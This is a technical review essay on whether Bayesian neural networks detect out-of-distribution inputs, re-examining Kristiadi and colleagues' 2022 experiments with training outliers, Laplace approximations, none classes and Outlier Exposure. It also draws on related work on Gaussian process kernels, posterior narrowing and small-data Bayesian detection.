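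The choice of training outliers may matter too. Kristiadi and colleagues repeated the image experiments with smoothed random noise in place of ImageNet, which would spare users from collecting real outliers. But the averages they report for this experiment include smooth noise among the test outliers, so the scores partly measure how well the classifiers recognise the kind of outlier they trained on. The detailed results in the appendix exclude that test set, so they are a better guide to performance on new kinds of outlier.

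### Losses of accuracy

In the abstract, Kristiadi and colleagues describe BNNs trained on outliers as "competitive to recent frequentist baselines". The average FPR95 on the CIFAR data sets supports this. But FPR95 depends only on confidence, so a classifier can separate outliers from ordinary inputs and still put the ordinary inputs in the wrong classes. Only the appendix reveals several cases in which accuracy collapsed:

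| Data set | Training outliers | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| TREC | Text | LA with none class | 43.4% |
| SST | Text | LA with mixed labels | 48.9% |
| SVHN | Smooth noise | LA with soft labels | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | Variational Bayes with soft labels | 1.0% |

Plain LA had an accuracy of 75.9% on TREC, but adding the none class made it misclassify more than half of ordinary questions and worsened its ECE. Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy much less, to 68.8%. The none class did poorly here even though it was the most natural of the four methods in Bayesian terms and worked well on the CIFAR averages.

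On SST, which has two classes, plain LA reached 78.0% accuracy. With mixed labels, accuracy was 48.9%, no better than random guessing, possibly because the Dirichlet term for outliers was too strong.

At a precision of $\gamma=10$, a network that cannot distinguish reviews from outliers does best by keeping its predictions close to even on every input. Moving from an even prediction to a probability of 0.9 for the correct class raises the log-likelihood by $\log(0.9/0.5)\approx0.59$ on a review, but the same move lowers it by $\log 70\approx4.25$ on an outlier, about seven times as much. Under the averaged Outlier Exposure term, the drop on an outlier would be only about 0.51.

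That explanation fits the soft-label failures less well, because a network should easily tell smooth noise from house numbers. Soft labels also apply the Dirichlet likelihood to the ordinary data, which harmed generalisation even with label smoothing. With noise as the training outliers, accuracy fell far more than the paper's general warning about this suggests. The 1.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is what random guessing would give, and on SVHN the trained network was right less often than a program that always answered "1", which would be right about 20% of the time.

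## Do the results show that missing outliers were the cause?

The lack of outliers in training explains most of the gap between BNNs and Outlier Exposure in these experiments, but it doesn't explain why BNNs detected outliers so badly without special training. Suppose two people have headaches and only one takes aspirin. An hour later, the aspirin may explain the whole difference between them, but a lack of aspirin didn't cause the headaches. Kristiadi and colleagues likewise measured a difference between methods, so they are right to call missing outliers the "cause" only of that difference.

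### Outliers or averaging?

Four of the paper's methods are nearly identical except in whether the network trained on outliers and whether a Laplace approximation (LA) averaged its predictions over many settings of the weights. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAP network | 52.4 | 81.0 | 10.0 | 14.3 |
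| LA | 53.6 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 22.8 | 54.0 | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| LA with the Outlier Exposure likelihood | 23.3 | 53.9 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The last two methods have identical accuracy on all five image data sets, so they probably share the same trained weights. Training on outliers lowered FPR95 by about 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on CIFAR-100, with or without the Laplace approximation (LA). Averaging never changed FPR95 by more than 1.2 points, so plain LA was about as good a detector as an ordinary network. Plain LA trailed Outlier Exposure, but the gap almost vanished once LA was also trained on outliers, so the lack of outliers was the cause for LA.

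Averaging did improve calibration. Kristiadi and colleagues set the width of LA's prior by minimising the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, on held-out ordinary images. This favours well-judged confidence on familiar inputs and doesn't take outliers into account. FPR95 depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so it stays the same if averaging lowers confidence without changing the order. Dividing a network's scores by a constant tuned on the same held-out images often improves calibration too and takes less computation, but the baselines do not include it.

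The size of the calibration gain is also doubtful, because the reported ECE figures can't follow the usual definition. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure misclassified 5.4% of test images, and its average confidence was about 96% or 97%. The usual ECE can't exceed the error rate plus the gap between average confidence and 100%, which together come to at most about 9%, but the reported value is 13.2%. The calculation may have weighted every confidence range equally, regardless of how many images each contained. The direction of the change may still be right, since LA and variational Bayes (VB) trained on outliers were also generally better calibrated than Outlier Exposure on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

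The VB results fit the diagnosis less well. Without outliers, VB had an average FPR95 of 36.5% on CIFAR-10, much better than LA. With outliers, its four variants scored between 28.0% and 40.4%, all worse than Outlier Exposure's 22.8%. Flipout, the more elaborate variational method, improved from 65.0% to 40.9% with a none class but was still 18 points worse than Outlier Exposure. Something besides missing outliers therefore limited the variational networks on CIFAR-10, perhaps the difficulty of fitting a distribution over the weights during training. On CIFAR-100, however, three of the four VB variants matched or beat Outlier Exposure.

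### A none class without a posterior

With a none class, LA had better averages than Outlier Exposure on both CIFAR data sets. But the two methods differ both in how they label outliers and in whether they average over weights. Separating these effects would require the score of an ordinary MAP network with a none class, which the paper's tables don't include. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig must have trained such networks, because LA starts from them.

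Kristiadi et al. added a none class to the Deep Ensemble, which they counted as a frequentist method. Its FPR95 fell from 32.3% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.3% to 44.4% on CIFAR-100, in both cases about three points better than the Laplace approximation (LA) with a none class. Training five networks takes much more compute than fitting LA to one, so LA may still offer the better trade-off. But the result shows that outliers and averaging over networks can work together without an explicit posterior. It also counts against the idea that BNNs gain more from outliers than other methods do.

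Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come close to supplying the missing control. Hein was again a co-author. They asked what an ideal classifier with unlimited data would learn from each way of labelling outliers. Let $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)$ be the probability that an input came from the labelled data and not from the training outliers, and let $p(k\mid x,\mathrm{in})$ be the probability of class $k$ if it did. With a none class, the ideal confidence is

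$$s_{\mathrm{NC}}(x)=p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\,\max_k p(k\mid x,\mathrm{in})$$

Under Outlier Exposure with $K$ classes, it is

$$s_{\mathrm{OE}}(x)=p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)\left[\max_k p(k\mid x,\mathrm{in})-\frac1K\right]+\frac1K$$

The second formula is a weighted average of two predictions. The network should give the usual class probabilities if the input is ordinary and $1/K$ to every class if it is an outlier, and the formula weights each prediction by the chance that it applies. Suppose an image has a 20% chance of being ordinary and, if so, a 90% chance of being a cat. With ten classes, the none class network gives "cat" a probability of $0.2\times0.9=0.18$, and Outlier Exposure gives it $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$.

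The difference between 0.18 and 0.26 does not matter by itself, because each method can have its own threshold. The choice of method matters only when the two rank inputs differently. For example, a second image with a 50% chance of being ordinary and a top class probability of 0.38 scores 0.19 with a none class, slightly above the cat's 0.18, but 0.24 under Outlier Exposure, slightly below the cat's 0.26. The ranking changes because Outlier Exposure puts a little more weight on how clear the label is.

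Outlier Exposure and a none class performed almost equally well when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the same architecture and schedule on five combinations of data. The average FPR95 was 60.83% without outliers, 19.53% with Outlier Exposure and 19.58% with a none class scored as in the BNN experiments. So a none class can perform well without a posterior. LA's small lead over Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 could be chance. Its 6.6-point lead on CIFAR-100 is harder to dismiss as chance, but only results from the missing MAP network could show how much of it came from averaging.

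### Far from the data

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that BNNs are still useful even though an ordinary network can train on outliers too, because Bayesian averaging protects against overconfidence far from the data, where the 2020 theorem applies. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which the training outliers come from a square extending from −6 to 6 along each axis. Outlier Exposure has sensible confidence near the data but becomes overconfident beyond the square. LA is less overconfident there with any of the four likelihoods.

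This is a real advantage because no finite set of outliers can cover an infinite plane. It matters more for measurements without a fixed range than for photographs. An ordinary network would need an addition, such as a generative model of the data, to get a similar guarantee. Kristiadi's thesis gives outlier training and Bayesian averaging the same roles. However, the toy problem is not evidence about the gap the paper set out to explain, which concerned images.

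### Would exact inference have been enough?

Researchers expected BNNs to detect outliers because weight settings that agree on familiar inputs should disagree on unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this disagreement. Their simplest counterexample has two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once we can tell from the data which one is right, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs where no data were collected.

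Real BNNs consider far more functions than two, but they also approximate the posterior, and a bad approximation could be to blame for bad detection. To exclude this possibility, D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks. With suitable priors on the weights, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that allows exact inference in regression problems. The prior then takes the form of a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

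$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the data and the new input. For a popular kernel called the RBF, the first term is constant and $k(x_*,x_i)$ shrinks as the distance between the inputs grows. The variance is therefore small near the data and large elsewhere, as an outlier detector needs.

The kernel of a ReLU network lacks both properties. Its first term varies from place to place, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between the kernel and distance. On a toy problem with two clusters of data, the uncertainty from a ReLU network's exact posterior followed the data poorly. Results were much the same for finite networks when they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally intensive method.

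On this account, BNNs detected outliers badly because their architecture and prior encoded unsuitable assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. A different remedy would be to change the prior. Networks with cosine activations, for example, produced uncertainties similar to those of the RBF kernel. But a prior that helps detection can harm prediction. On data from a periodic function, the RBF kernel had about twice the test error of a periodic kernel (0.029 against 0.014), but the periodic kernel gave low uncertainty far from the data because it extended the pattern there.

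The evidence comes mainly from small problems. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge in an earlier version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that limited computing power restricted them to low-dimensional data. The later paper adds pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. It also warns that the link between the RBF kernel and the density of the data probably breaks down as the number of dimensions grows. So a better prior has not been tested as a remedy for photographs.

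None of this contradicts Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments. D'Angelo and Henning write that training controls a network's uncertainty only on familiar data unless it includes outliers. They also compare specifying a prior's behaviour on chosen inputs to training on outliers, since both require someone to choose the inputs in advance. Their theory explains why outliers help, because the outlier likelihood provides some useful information about unfamiliar inputs and the prior provides none. It also fits the results for CSGHMC without training outliers, which did worse than LA on CIFAR-10 and about as badly on CIFAR-100, despite its more elaborate approximation. The theory is harder to reconcile with the old hope that accurate Bayesian inference would be enough.

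### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Li and colleagues distinguish doubt about an input's label from doubt about whether the input is an outlier. They argue that Outlier Exposure, Bayesian averaging and an extra class all fail to fix the underlying problem.

Li and colleagues object to Bayesian averaging because, as ordinary data accumulate, the posterior narrows and different settings of the weights come to give the same predictions. If differing predictions were the right sign of an outlier, no input would be an outlier once the training set was large enough. They tested this with a last-layer Laplace approximation for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. More training data made it worse at detecting outliers, and its performance approached that of the MAP network.

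This supports the 2022 paper's diagnosis, and it may explain why averaging added so little to detection in that paper. The CIFAR training sets contain 50,000 images each, which could leave the posterior too narrow for the predictions of sampled networks to differ much. Including outliers in the likelihood instead moves the centre of the posterior towards weights that give low confidence on outliers. Adding more training images and more outliers would not undo that effect.

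Li and colleagues object that Outlier Exposure lowers a network's confidence on inputs that it could have classified correctly. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with outliers and one without. Training with outliers improved detection on most test sets that contained new classes, but not on MNIST. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles or conditions. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by only 0.2 points, but ordinary images cannot test for this harm. Their chart for corrupted photographs shows calibration error, not accuracy, so it doesn't measure this harm either.

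The case against an extra class rests on a small experiment. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two kinds of object are a very poor sample of all possible outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a none class, using varied photographs as outliers. It let through only 7.5% of house numbers but 55.2% of CIFAR-100 images, so outliers that resemble the known classes remain a problem even with a large and varied training collection.

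The more basic objection is that these methods measure the wrong kind of doubt. It does not apply to the none class's probability, which estimates whether the input is an outlier. Li and colleagues concede that adding a new class is the most natural fix, provided that its examples represent the outliers the network will encounter. But the objection applies to the usual score, which multiplies $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)$ by the top class probability. A smudged digit that is certainly ordinary but equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 scores $1\times0.5=0.5$. An input with a 50% chance of being an outlier, but an obvious label if it is ordinary, also scores 0.5.

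Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by using the none class probability alone. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 improved from 7.5% to 2.4% on house numbers but worsened from 55.2% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100 images. Even a network without outlier training did better on the latter, at 60.4%. The none class had been trained to recognize the training outliers, and the CIFAR-100 images, which are closely related to CIFAR-10, looked different from those. Doubt about the label still catches some outliers that the none class misses, even if it may be the wrong quantity in principle.

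### Bayesian detection since 2022

Some researchers still look for gains without training outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) reasoned that BNNs should help most when ordinary data are scarce, so they trained on at most 5,000 images. They used the entropy of the predictions to detect outliers and measured the false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as outliers. With 5,000 MNIST digits for training and Fashion-MNIST clothing as the outliers, this rate was 71.0% for an ordinary network and 21.4% for a BNN. The result fits Li and colleagues' argument, since a small training set leaves the posterior wide.

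The advantage nearly disappeared on a harder problem. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the figures were 54.2% and 53.5%. The BNN's lead was larger with other scores, but the best of them still gave 51.3%. On MNIST, the BNNs were also more accurate, especially with only 500 training images (92.6% against 84.2%), so part of their lead may come from better classification. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, proposed measuring how much a network's top raw score varies across settings of the weights. This measure did better than mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement, but only matched the entropy of the averaged prediction.

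Shen and colleagues built more directly on the 2022 paper, which they cite for its ways of bringing outliers into BNNs. Their method attaches small Bayesian modules to an ordinary network and trains them so that the random variation in their weights grows on outliers. To test whether uncertainty could also separate different kinds of outlier, they trained on MNIST and used the uncertainty scores to sort images into MNIST digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their method sorted 68.1% correctly. The VBOE baseline, apparently VB with the Outlier Exposure likelihood, reached 60.7%, well above plain VB and ordinary Outlier Exposure, which each reached only about 42%. In a second test, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, VBOE scored 83.7% and Outlier Exposure 84.0%, so the posterior again brought no improvement.
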